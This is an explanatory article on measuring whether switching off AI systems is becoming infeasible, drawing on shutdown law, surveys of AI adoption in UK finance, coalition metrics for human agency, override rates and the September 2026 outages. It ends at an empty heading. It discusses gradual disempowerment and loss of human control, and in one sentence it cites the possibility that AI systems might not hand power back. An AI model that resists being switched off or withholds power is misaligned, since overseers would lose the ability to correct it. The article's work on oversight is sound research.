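# Indicators that switching off AI systems is becoming infeasible

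## What would make switching off AI infeasible, and what could reveal it?

Switching off an artificial intelligence (AI) system means stopping the software or cutting off access to it. This is easy for a chatbot on one person's laptop. It is harder when a hospital uses the system to sort patients or a bank uses it to screen payments, because a person or another system has to take over the work. A society could therefore keep the legal right and the technical means to switch off its AI but lose the practical ability, once too much depends on AI for anyone to accept the consequences. Indicators are quantities that people can measure repeatedly to see whether switching off is becoming harder.

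### Means, authority and cost

Switching off an AI system requires access to the machines that run it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that this is fairly easy while AI systems stay inside data centres. It may become harder if governments lose the means to restrain AI, and Barnett (2026) lists ways this could happen in *The Closing Window*: chips could spread to places that no government tracks, or a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy.

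Someone able to switch off an AI system may still lack the legal authority to order it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and within hours the company withdrew both from all users. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the order's likely legal basis plausible but untested, and urged Congress to set standards and a process for such orders.

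People often lack the technical means or legal authority to stop a harmful AI system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis. Where a stop was possible but absent, deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly continued because nobody had clear legal authority to stop them, while for vehicles and robots the main gap was technical capacity. Because Perez classifies the gap as either legal or technical, the figures don't show how often someone could have stopped a system but judged it too expensive.

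The disruption a shutdown would cause is a separate obstacle, and lawmakers have begun to consider it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability. A clause that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes would also have required them to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, addresses all three obstacles. Large developers would have to remain technically able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The bill does not specify how to measure that risk or what level of it would rule out a shutdown.

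Whether switching off AI is becoming infeasible, as distinct from unlawful or technically impossible, is a question about this cost.

### Why reliance would raise the cost

The best-known argument that switching off AI could become infeasible is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security. It argues that firms that decline to rely on AI fall behind firms that do, so most adopt it whether or not they want to. Operations run by AI then move so fast that only more AI can keep up. Under the heading "Irreversible Entanglement", the paper describes a point at which essential infrastructure and markets would risk collapse without AI, and people have lost the skills to take the work back. It compares this to a power grid, which a country can shut off only with immense harm to itself, and concludes that "the cost of pressing the off switch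 grows more and more prohibitive". A military that gave up AI while its rivals kept it would also be outmatched.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no measurements for this forecast. Their grid comparison illustrates full entanglement but doesn't show how close any society is to it. Their argument also conflates two obstacles to giving up AI. If rivals gave it up at the same time, the competitive disadvantage would largely disappear, but people would still lack the skills they had lost.

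Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an organisation can be technically able to stop an AI system yet face strong practical pressure to keep it running. It may have the legal authority and physical access to intervene and still find intervention harder every year, because it has no workable alternative. They do not regard this as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, rehearsed transitions and staff who keep their expertise all make a system easier to interrupt. Their list of what determines the capacity to intervene therefore includes dependence and fallback capacity as separate factors, alongside authority and the ability to isolate a system. They do not provide a scale for these factors or a formula for combining them.

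AI also does not have to be very good to become entangled in society. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios, draws on older research that attributes technological lock-in less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others. A mediocre system could become hard to remove if enough contracts and work schedules depended on it. Barnett rates societal dependence as "difficult" to reverse, which is milder than the same paper's rating of "almost impossible" for the release of a dangerous model.

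### A working definition

Withdrawal means ceasing to use AI for a function, so that people or simpler tools take it over or the function stops. Withdrawal of a given scope within a given time is feasible while its cost stays below what the decision-maker would accept to avoid the danger. With *s* for the scope, *t* for the time allowed, *C* for the cost and *A* for the most that the decision-maker would accept, the condition is:

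*C*(*s*, *t*) < *A*(*s*, *t*)

*C* rises as an institution loses its alternatives and falls when it rebuilds them. *A* rises after a frightening accident and falls when the danger looks remote or doubtful. People can also disagree about *A* while agreeing about *C*. In the June 2026 dispute, as Rozenshtein recounts it, a former White House official said that a flaw in the model's safeguards could make a cyber weapon operable, and Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities. Barnett adds a reason to expect *A* to be too low: the costs of restraint are immediate and visible, even where the risks of carrying on are larger. Measuring cost alone therefore cannot show whether switching off is feasible. A cost that doubles may still be acceptable if the danger has tripled, and a modest cost may be too much for a government that does not believe in the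 danger.

In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department receives 30 patients an hour at busy times. An AI system reads each patient's symptoms and vital signs and proposes a level of urgency, which a nurse confirms in four minutes, so two nurses can keep up. Without the AI, a nurse working from a printed protocol needs ten minutes per patient, so the same two nurses could sort 12 patients an hour, or 40 percent of arrivals. This percentage is the fallback coverage, the share of the required output that the fallback (the people, tools and procedures that would carry out the function without AI) could deliver.

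If the hospital has to withdraw the system within an hour, it borrows one nurse from a ward, which raises coverage to 60 percent. Each hour, 12 patients join the queue without being triaged, and some of them may be having heart attacks. Given a year, the hospital can instead hire and train three more nurses for each shift. Coverage then reaches 100 percent, and the remaining cost is the nurses' wages.

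Whether withdrawal is feasible also depends on how dangerous the system is. If the developer discovers that it underrates a serious condition in one patient in 10,000, that is one patient every 20 days at 500 patients a day. The managers would probably pay the wages to be rid of the fault, but they would not accept an unsorted queue tonight, so withdrawal is feasible over a year but not in an hour. If the fault affected one patient in 50, it would occur about every 100 minutes at busy times. The unsorted queue might well be less harmful than that, which would make withdrawal in an hour feasible even though it would be as disruptive and expensive as before.

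More time usually makes withdrawal less disruptive, but a slow withdrawal avoids less of the danger. If a fault affects one patient in 10,000, for example, a year's delay exposes up to 18 more people to it. For some dangers, a year is too long to wait. An institution's reversion time, the time it needs to move a function from AI to its fallback, therefore sets a practical limit. If the AI must be switched off sooner than that, part of the work stops.

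### What goes off, and what takes its place

Four cases need separate treatment: withdrawing one model, one provider, all AI in one function, or all AI across an economy. The hospital could drop one faulty model and go back to last year's version. If it had to drop the provider, it might also lose the software that writes up its patient notes. The case above covers removing all AI from triage. That calculation assumed neighbouring hospitals had room for diverted ambulances, but they would not if AI stopped across the whole economy, because their systems would have stopped too.

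The disruption from switching off AI nationwide is not the sum of the disruption measured at each institution separately, so good results from one hospital's drill are weak evidence that a national withdrawal would go well. Perez finds the same pattern in older technologies. Halting one train affects the rest of the railway, and abruptly stopping a process plant can cause the release that the stop was supposed to prevent.

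None of the four scopes covers a halt to AI development. The regime Barnett describes would prohibit the largest new training runs but let people keep using existing models, partly to limit the costs. A society that depends heavily on today's AI could therefore still tolerate such a halt.

Going back to last year's model is replacement rather than withdrawal in the strict sense, because the hospital swaps one AI model or provider for another and triage depends on AI as much as before. The two are easy to confuse, since both begin with switching something off. The U.S. House of Representatives bill puts them in a single item, which provides for moving a dependent operation "to a backup system or an earlier version". An earlier version is a replacement, but a backup system might be either another model or five nurses with a printed protocol. Most AI shutdowns so far, including the one in June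 2026, left users with other models to use, so they are much better evidence about replacement than about withdrawal.

Under European Union financial regulation, firms keep a register of their technology suppliers that records some of these matters separately, though it covers information technology in general rather than AI in particular. The field list on regalert.today has separate entries for how easily the firm could replace the provider, whether it could bring the service back in-house, and the impact of discontinuing the service. The European Banking Authority confirms that the register also records, for each business function, a target recovery time and the impact of discontinuing the function. These entries provide most of what a record of AI dependence would need, but the in-house entry doesn't show whether a firm could stop using AI. A bank that stopped renting a model and ran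 one on its own computers would have brought the service in-house while still using AI.

Heavy use of AI also does not prove dependence, which is the loss suffered if the AI is removed. An office may draft every letter with a chatbot and lose only ten minutes a day without it. A laboratory that consults a model once a month may depend on it more, if nobody on the staff can check the model's calculation. In the invented hospital, the system handles every patient from the first day, so its use starts at 100 percent and cannot rise, but dependence can still grow. If nurses stop practising unaided triage and come to need fifteen minutes per patient, the fallback coverage of the two on duty drops from 40 to 27 percent, while the number of users and queries stays the same.

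### Entrenchment, and what a good indicator needs

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem before modern AI, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains this entrenchment as interdependence, because people have to change many other technologies to change one mature technology.

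Collingridge also looked for signs of inflexibility that an observer could see directly in a technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists them as long lead times, large units, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge applied them to nuclear power and the space shuttle, among other cases. These signs only partly fit AI. Data centres are large and capital-intensive, but an operator can stop a model in minutes, and much of the disruption would arise because users had lost the staff and neglected the procedures they would need to work without it. Indicators for AI therefore have to cover users' ability to do without it as well as the hardware.

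His remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy objects that nobody can estimate what must be given up to stay flexible while a technology is new, so the advice doesn't help anyone decide how much flexibility to keep. This is a real problem for a hospital deciding how many spare nurses to keep in case of a failure it has never seen. But Croy also holds that prediction improves gradually, and that most technologies are somewhere between the stage when nobody can predict their effects and the stage when those effects are already clear. If indicators are useful at all, they are useful in that middle period.

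An indicator of lost human skill is useful only if it moves before the loss is complete. *The enrichment paradox (2026)* presents a mathematical model in which incremental improvements in AI can push human skill past a threshold, after which it suddenly collapses. Recovery is much harder than decline in the model because the rate at which people relearn a skill depends on how much of it they still have. If the relation were proportional, a workforce with 1 percent of its old skill would at first regain it fifty times more slowly than one with 50 percent. Good textbooks or simulators would make relearning depend less on remaining skill, which would weaken the conclusion. But if the model's assumption holds even roughly, a measure that registers only the final collapse comes too late to help.

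The measurement must also be repeatable in the same way, since a single reading cannot show a trend. Drills that an institution can schedule are therefore more suitable than major outages, which are rare and differ from one another. The indicator must also respond to dependence and not merely to popularity. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the loss that dependence would cause has not yet happened. Subscriptions and queries are easy to count but are weak evidence of dependence. Observing dependence directly requires seeing how much of the work still gets done when the AI is unavailable for a while, whether because of a drill or an accident.

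The candidate indicators fall into five families: how much critical infrastructure and decision-making runs through AI, how much is lost when AI services stop, whether people can still do the work unaided, how few providers supply the AI, and how quickly institutions can return to manual operation. All five relate to *C*, the cost of withdrawal. None measures what a government or hospital would accept to escape a danger. Barnett, writing about restraint on AI development as a whole, doubts that any reliable indicator exists ahead of a point of no return, and advises governments to act early instead of waiting for one.

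## How much critical infrastructure and decision-making runs through AI?

Counting how much work passes through AI is the easiest way to look for growing dependence, and regulators already do it. A survey can count the organisations that use AI at all, the tasks or transactions that pass through it, the decisions it makes or initiates, or the outcomes that would be different without it. These counts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same organisation.

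Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. An AI system reads every claim and recommends paying or refusing it. The system settles claims under £500 on its own, which account for 300 a day, and clerks decide the other 700 after seeing its recommendations. A survey of adoption would count this insurer as one user, the same as a rival that uses AI only to take meeting minutes, even though AI reads all of the insurer's claims and decides 30 percent of them. To estimate how often the recommendations change the result, the insurer gives its clerks a random sample of claims without them, and the clerks reach a different result in 4 percent of cases.

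AI handles all of this insurer's claims work or almost none of it, depending on how its share is measured. The 4 percent figure is the closest measure of what AI changes, but it understates the effect of a sudden shutdown because the clerks in the experiment had no time limit. If clerks can decide only 500 claims a day without AI, half of each day's claims would remain undecided.

Official surveys mostly report the first three shares, because these need only records or a questionnaire, whereas the fourth needs an experiment. Some surveys go a little further, including the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), for which interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. It covers whether a business uses AI, what percentage of its staff do, how often, and how important the tools are to the business.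 The question about importance comes closest to measuring dependence, although a manager's opinion can't replace a test of working without the tools.

### Four surveys of British finance

British financial regulators have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. The third survey was *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75 percent used AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. The median firm had nine separate applications of AI, while the median large international bank had 49.

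The regulators also found that 55 percent of use cases involved some degree of automated decision-making. The Bank of England classed 24 percent of those as semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to leave critical or ambiguous ones to human oversight. Only 2 percent of all use cases were fully autonomous.

The Bank of England published the fourth round of its survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86 percent of the 196 firms that replied used AI. The regulators cautioned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the survey's scope had changed. A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which covered AI agents, systems that can carry out a task in several steps instead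 of only answering a question. Of these firms, 80 percent already used agents and another 14 percent planned to introduce them within a year.

Few firms give their agents broad autonomy. DIGIT reports that 80 percent used agents to support human decisions, 46 percent let them carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. Only 2 percent had agents that could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

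Both surveys produced a figure of 2 percent for the most autonomous systems, but the figures aren't comparable, so they can't show whether autonomy changed over the two years. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms, about two of the 105. A firm with fifty AI systems counts once in the 2026 figure, whether it gave broad autonomy to one of them or to all fifty.

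No more than 9 percent of firms expected to use agents within the coming year for the most sensitive work, such as executing trades, initiating payments and approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report. Both findings depend on what the firms count as agents or AI. Trading firms have used conventional programs to place orders automatically for decades, so a low figure for AI does not mean that people place the orders.

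The most common kind of AI also differs between the surveys. In 2024 it was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees, with 32 percent of use cases. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17 percent. By 2026 generative AI, a closely related category, accounted for 56 percent of reported systems. If a government ordered banks to stop using large language models, they could keep using gradient boosting, so the 2024 adoption rate of 75 percent was a poor measure of how disruptive such an order would be. The 2026 rate is a better measure, though a firm with one chatbot still counts as a user.

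The IT supplier Finastra found that 99 percent of UK financial firms used AI, as Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports. The regulators' figure was 86 percent. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) put the share of financial firms adopting AI at some level at 81 percent. Only 40 percent described their adoption as advanced, and 14 percent regarded AI as transformational to their strategy and competitive advantage. The adoption rate is also close to its maximum, so it is now nearly useless as a warning.

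Exchanges and payment systems are critical infrastructure in the narrow sense that other firms cannot trade without them. In the 2024 survey, financial market infrastructure, the sector that includes them, had the lowest AI adoption, at 57 percent, compared with 95 percent among insurers. The 57 percent figure is shaky because this sector and two others together supplied only 31 of the 118 responses. If it holds, the firms whose failure would hurt the most other firms were the slowest to adopt AI, and an average across all financial firms would hide that.

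### Government and software

Financial authorities use AI less than the firms they supervise. Of the 130 central banks and other regulators in the Cambridge survey, 48 percent were exploring AI or not engaging with it, 33 percent were running pilots and 18 percent were scaling up. The authorities use AI mainly for supervision. About 31 percent had piloted or deployed it to detect market misconduct, and 27 percent to supervise firms' anti-money-laundering controls. These percentages again count institutions, and don't show whether a regulator's AI examines every trade on an exchange or a few hundred documents a year.

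The number of entries in a public inventory of government AI is also a weak measure of dependence. US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses with one entry per system or application, so a system that drafts press releases counts as much as one that helps decide benefit claims. A growing inventory means that agencies are finding more uses for AI or reporting them more diligently. Readers have to check each entry to learn whether any of the systems would be hard to give up.

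Software engineering is the most mature use of AI in finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found it fully deployed at 42 percent of firms and in development at another 33 percent. It also warned that manual review is becoming less effective because AI now produces so much code so quickly. Programs written by AI would keep running after the AI was switched off, but the shutdown would stop the writing of new code and some repairs to existing code. A bank with a very high share of AI-written software could therefore notice little in the first week, then struggle when the first serious bug appeared if none of its engineers understood the code.

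None of these figures covers electricity or hospitals, and finance is a poor guide to either. A bank can often hold a payment for an hour while somebody checks it, but a grid operator must constantly balance supply and demand. A small share of decisions made by AI could therefore matter more on a power grid than a large share in an insurer's back office.

### Measures of AI's wider influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, propose a broader set of measures. They worry that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking, without any sudden takeover. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also want comparable measures for culture, such as how much widely consumed content AI produces, and for politics, such as the part AI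 plays in legal processes and policy-making.

The data for these proposals are limited. National accounts divide income between labour and capital and have no line for AI, so a statistician would have to decide which profits and software spending to attribute to it. The result could also understate how much depends on AI. If an accountancy firm replaces ten clerks who earned £400,000 between them with a £40,000 subscription, it spends a tenth as much on AI as it did on the clerks for the same work. Cheap AI would contribute little to GDP even if a great deal depended on it, as is already true of tap water.

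The share of corporate decisions has better support, since the UK regulators' questions about autonomy are an early attempt to measure something like it. However, the regulators count use cases or firms rather than decisions, and a single use case may involve anywhere from a few decisions a year to millions.

In politics, much of the evidence consists of single events. The *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, by a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, collects such events, including Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella had previously been a chatbot that helped citizens use online government services. The appointment alone doesn't show how much the government relies on Diella. Measuring that would require counting the decisions Diella makes and finding out how many of them an official can reverse.

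*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, gathers indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems and sets them beside recent news. It warns of a world in which AI becomes "indispensable to the economy, culture, and state". But AI can be influential without being indispensable. A recommendation algorithm may shape what millions of people watch every evening, yet the broadcaster could replace it with a fixed schedule in a day.

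### Who can still decide?

All these shares treat decisions as separate items, each made by either a person or an AI. But groups such as boards, courts and committees make many important decisions, and *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, offers a way to measure AI's part in those. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

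Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can settle a question. Minimal coalition size is the number of members such a group needs, and composition is how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

In a hypothetical panel of five people who award licences by majority vote, any three can decide. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

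| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Once AI systems hold three of the five seats, they can carry a decision without the two remaining people, who can no longer carry one even when they agree. The number of three-member coalitions made up only of people is an early indicator of this change. It falls from ten to four when AI takes the first seat, while people still hold four of the five votes. After AI takes a second seat, people keep their majority but can decide alone only if all three agree. The minimum number of votes needed stays at three throughout, so tracking it alone would not reveal the change.

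Size does change when people leave and nobody fills their seats. If the panel shrinks from five people to three because AI now prepares the cases, two people are enough to decide. Moon and Boudreaux call this route human disenfranchisement, and they call the route in the table AI enfranchisement. They also describe a less visible route, agenda control, in which AI influences which options reach the people who vote. If a program cuts 200 applications to a shortlist of three and five people then cast all the votes, a count of seats will show full human control unless it treats the shortlisting as a separate decision.

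The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides every question. The panel in the last row has already reached it if the three AI systems are copies of one another and always vote alike, because together they win every vote, even with two people on the panel. The panel looks far from the end state only if the systems are assumed to vote independently, in which case nine of its ten minimal coalitions include a person. It would therefore be more sensible to count identical systems as one member with three votes.

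People who lose the vote may still be able to take it back. The licensing authority could refill the seats within a week if the law allows it and three qualified people are available. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why reversal might fail: the AI systems might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many decision-making structures at once would be costly and complex. Only the last two concern the burden of withdrawing AI, and a tally of coalitions measures neither. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise to do it.

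The coalition metrics suit bodies with written voting rules. They are harder to apply to a company whose chief executive formally makes decisions but in practice approves whatever the finance department recommends. They are also still a proposal. Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion they describe, and Boudreaux said in June 2026 that he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to apply the idea to new models.

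### How often do people overrule the machine?

Boudreaux's trends to watch include how often people override an AI's proposals when they must formally approve them, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks fall under the AI's authority. For software operations, Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, suggest measuring what fraction of certain actions AI tools initiate, such as releasing new code, repairing faults or issuing access credentials, and how often people override those actions. They predict that the fraction initiated by AI will rise and the override rate will fall in organisations that make AI easy to deploy without strengthening the limits on its authority. The paper is theoretical and has no data on either measure.

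A falling override rate is hard to interpret because it can mean that the AI is making fewer errors or that reviewers are catching fewer of them. If reviewers never reject good proposals, the override rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. An AI that errs in 0.1 percent of its proposals has an override rate of 0.1 percent if its reviewer catches every error. An AI that errs in 2 percent of its proposals has the same override rate if its reviewer catches only one error in twenty, but that reviewer approves 19 bad proposals in every 1,000.

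Shu and Wei warn about people who "merely ratify machine-structured decisions" under time pressure, with little knowledge of what is going on and no good alternatives. In such cases, a person's signature makes them formally responsible but isn't evidence that they made the decision.

Two further measurements would distinguish these cases. An institution could plant known errors among the proposals and count how many the reviewer finds, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If it planted 100 errors, the careful reviewer would find all of them and the other would find about five. It could also measure how long the reviewer spends on each proposal. Someone who approves 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day averages less than 29 seconds on each, which may be plenty for a parking fine but is far too little for a mortgage. The institution can repeat both tests every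 month without waiting for a real accident.

Even when measured well, an override rate reflects how people oversee an AI system, not whether they could work without it. A radiologist may be excellent at spotting the AI's mistakes but unable to read all of the day's scans without it. A clerk may approve everything unread because the work hardly matters, in which case the office could stop using the AI immediately.

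### What weighting can repair

The general objection to all these shares is that they measure use, not dependence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everybody used AI to write all their code, programmers might be helpless or might just be getting more done. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector.

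The objection is correct, but weighting each use by how critical it is partly answers it. The 2024 UK survey did this in a simple way by asking firms to rate the materiality of their use cases, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible impact on the firm's solvency. Firms rated 62 percent as low, 22 percent as medium and 16 percent as high. Only 12 percent of foundation model use cases were rated high, so these models were then used for somewhat less important work than AI in general. Weighting can also reveal a change that a plain count understates. Between 2024 and 2026, outside suppliers' share of all AI systems at the surveyed firms rose from 33 to 39 percent, while their share of the highly material ones rose from 35 to 53 percent.

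Shu and Wei's theory uses a more elaborate weighting, which multiplies the rate at which a system makes decisions, the average impact of each decision, the number of places where it takes effect, and the fraction of decisions that the system may carry out without anyone being able to substantively reverse them. Under this formula, a chatbot that answers a million trivial questions can score lower than a program that shuts a few valves. But the formula has no units for impact, so two analysts could score the same system very differently.

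Weighting functions by importance can greatly change the measured share that relies on AI. For example, a bank with ten functions might use AI in eight minor ones, such as taking minutes and drafting advertisements, but not in settling payments or screening them for fraud. Its unweighted share is 80 percent. The bank then divides 100 points among the functions according to the damage that losing each for a day would do, giving one point to each minor function and 46 to each of the other two. Its weighted share is 8 percent. If the bank starts using AI in fraud screening, the unweighted share rises from 80 to 90 percent, while the weighted share rises from 8 to 54 percent, which would be good reason to investigate.

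But 54 percent is still a measure of use. The bank may have kept its old rule-based filter, which could screen 95 percent of payments at an acceptable standard if the AI stopped. To turn the weighted share into a rough measure of dependence, each function's weight has to be multiplied by the part of the work that its fallback could not do:

*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of function *i*, *a*ᵢ is the share of it that runs through AI, and *f*ᵢ is the fallback coverage for that share. If all fraud screening runs through AI and the eight minor functions have complete fallbacks, the bank scores 46 × 0.05, or 2.3 points out of 100. If the bank later scraps the old filter and its remaining staff could screen only a fifth of payments, the score rises to 46 × 0.8, or 36.8, even though its AI use hasn't changed.

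The sum also assumes that functions fail independently. If the bank must screen payments before settling them, losing the screening AI also stops settlement, even though settlement itself uses no AI. The true figure is then higher than 36.8.

Materiality ratings are biased because firms judge a system's importance largely by its effect on themselves. A small company that processes payments for forty others might rate an AI system as moderately important to its own solvency, even though the system's failure would stop business at all forty. A regulator assessing whether society could withdraw AI would have to decide for itself how much weight to give each system, or at least ask the forty customers how much they depend on it.

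Surveys can provide at least rough values for *w* and *a*, but *f* is still missing, and most firms are unlikely to find it in their existing records. In the Cambridge survey, 55 percent of financial firms and 76 percent of large institutions said they had difficulty measuring the value of the AI they already use.

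## What does it cost when AI services stop?

Few firms know how much work they could do without AI, but every AI outage gives them a chance to find out. While the service is down, people switch to another tool, do the work by hand or wait, and an employer can count what still gets done. The cost depends on how much output the firm loses per hour, how long the outage lasts, how much of the work substitutes can carry, how much people catch up afterwards, and what else fails because the work is late. A rough formula combines these:

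*L* = *vh*(1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) + *k*

*L* is the total loss, *v* is the value of the output that normally passes through AI each hour, and *h* is the number of hours. Substitutes replace a share *u* of that output, people later make up a share *r* of the rest, and *k* is the cost of delays and knock-on failures. These substitutes include rival AI services, but fallback coverage counts only what a firm could do without AI. An outage at one provider can therefore look harmless to a firm that has no fallback at all.

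How much lost work people can make up after an outage depends on the kind of work. A taxi company whose AI dispatcher fails for three hours on a Friday night loses most of that evening's fares for good, while a law firm that loses its drafting assistant for the same three hours finishes the contract on Monday.

### Three hours and thirty days

The hypothetical insurer described earlier receives 1,000 claims a day, and its clerks can decide only 500 a day without AI. Suppose its office is open ten hours a day, every day, and can decide up to 1,200 claims a day with AI. A three-hour outage leaves 150 claims undecided. The office clears them the next day with its spare capacity, and the only cost is perhaps £300 of staff time answering calls from customers.

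A 30-day outage lasts 300 working hours, 100 times as long as a three-hour outage, so simple scaling gives a cost of £30,000. But the backlog grows by 500 claims a day until it reaches 15,000, and the office needs another 75 days to clear it after the AI returns. If clerks take claims in order of arrival, the 35,000 customers who file between day 10 and day 45 wait more than ten days for a decision. If the insurer owes each of them £20 for the delay, it pays £700,000, about 23 times the scaled estimate.

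The office eventually decides every claim in both cases, so *r* is 1, the formula's first term is zero, and the entire cost comes from *k*. The cost would be higher if, for example, a garage went out of business while waiting for the insurer to pay for repairs.

A long outage also gives people time to adapt. If by day 10 the insurer has hired enough temporary clerks to decide 1,000 claims a day, the backlog stops growing at 5,000 and nobody waits more than about five days. The insurer then pays wages instead of compensation. The cost of an extra hour without AI is close to zero at first, rises as the backlog grows, and can fall again once new staff are trained, so no single hourly figure applies to the whole outage.

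### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within a few hours of each other. Outages at a single provider are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

The times below are in UTC. They come from Pulsetic's copies of the providers' status updates, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), and from news reports by Xinhua (*Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026), CircleID (*ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*) and Notebookcheck (*ChatGPT and Claude downtime*).

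| Time (UTC) | Service | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | Claude | A separate, brief incident affects the Sonnet 5 model |
| 13:23 | Claude | Errors begin on several of the most capable models |
| 13:30 | Grok | Outage begins on the website, mobile apps and API |
| 13:41 | Claude | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | ChatGPT, Codex | A routing error begins |
| 14:58 | ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI opens an incident on its status page |
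| 15:17 | ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 15:25 | Claude | Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have raised error rates |
| 16:16 | Claude | The disruption ends |
| 16:55 | ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| about 17:00 | Grok | Service returns after three and a half hours |

All three companies had open incidents for 78 minutes, from 14:58 to 16:16, although most Claude models had recovered well before the end. OpenAI's outage lasted 34 minutes if only the routing error counts, or almost two hours according to its status page. Both figures may be right, because Xinhua reports that the page later showed another period of errors. Multiplying an hourly cost by the length of the ChatGPT outage could therefore give totals that differ by a factor of more than three, depending on which length is used.

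The failures affected more than chatbots. Programmers had trouble using Codex and Claude Code, which write and edit software, and office workers had trouble with Claude Cowork. Other companies' programs also got errors when they called Claude or Grok through an API, the interface that lets one piece of software use another. The outage happened mid-morning on the US East Coast and late afternoon in much of Europe, so it probably interrupted more work than it would have ten hours later.

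Many AI systems kept working. Anthropic's list of affected models did not include its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now* described Haiku as apparently unaffected. Users of the AI search engine Perplexity had reported no problems when Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* was published. Models running on people's own computers did not depend on any of the three providers.

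It is unclear whether Google's Gemini also had an outage. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, pointed out that Google never posted an incident, and the complaint-tracking site Downdetector collected only about 500 reports. But Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, found that outside monitoring had picked up a short rise in failures of Gemini's API. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), put Gemini's trouble between 14:45 and 15:15 UTC, almost exactly the half hour of OpenAI's routing error. People who could not reach ChatGPT may have switched to Gemini in large numbers. Some users may also have blamed Gemini by mistake, but that would not explain the API failures.

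### Was there a shared cause?

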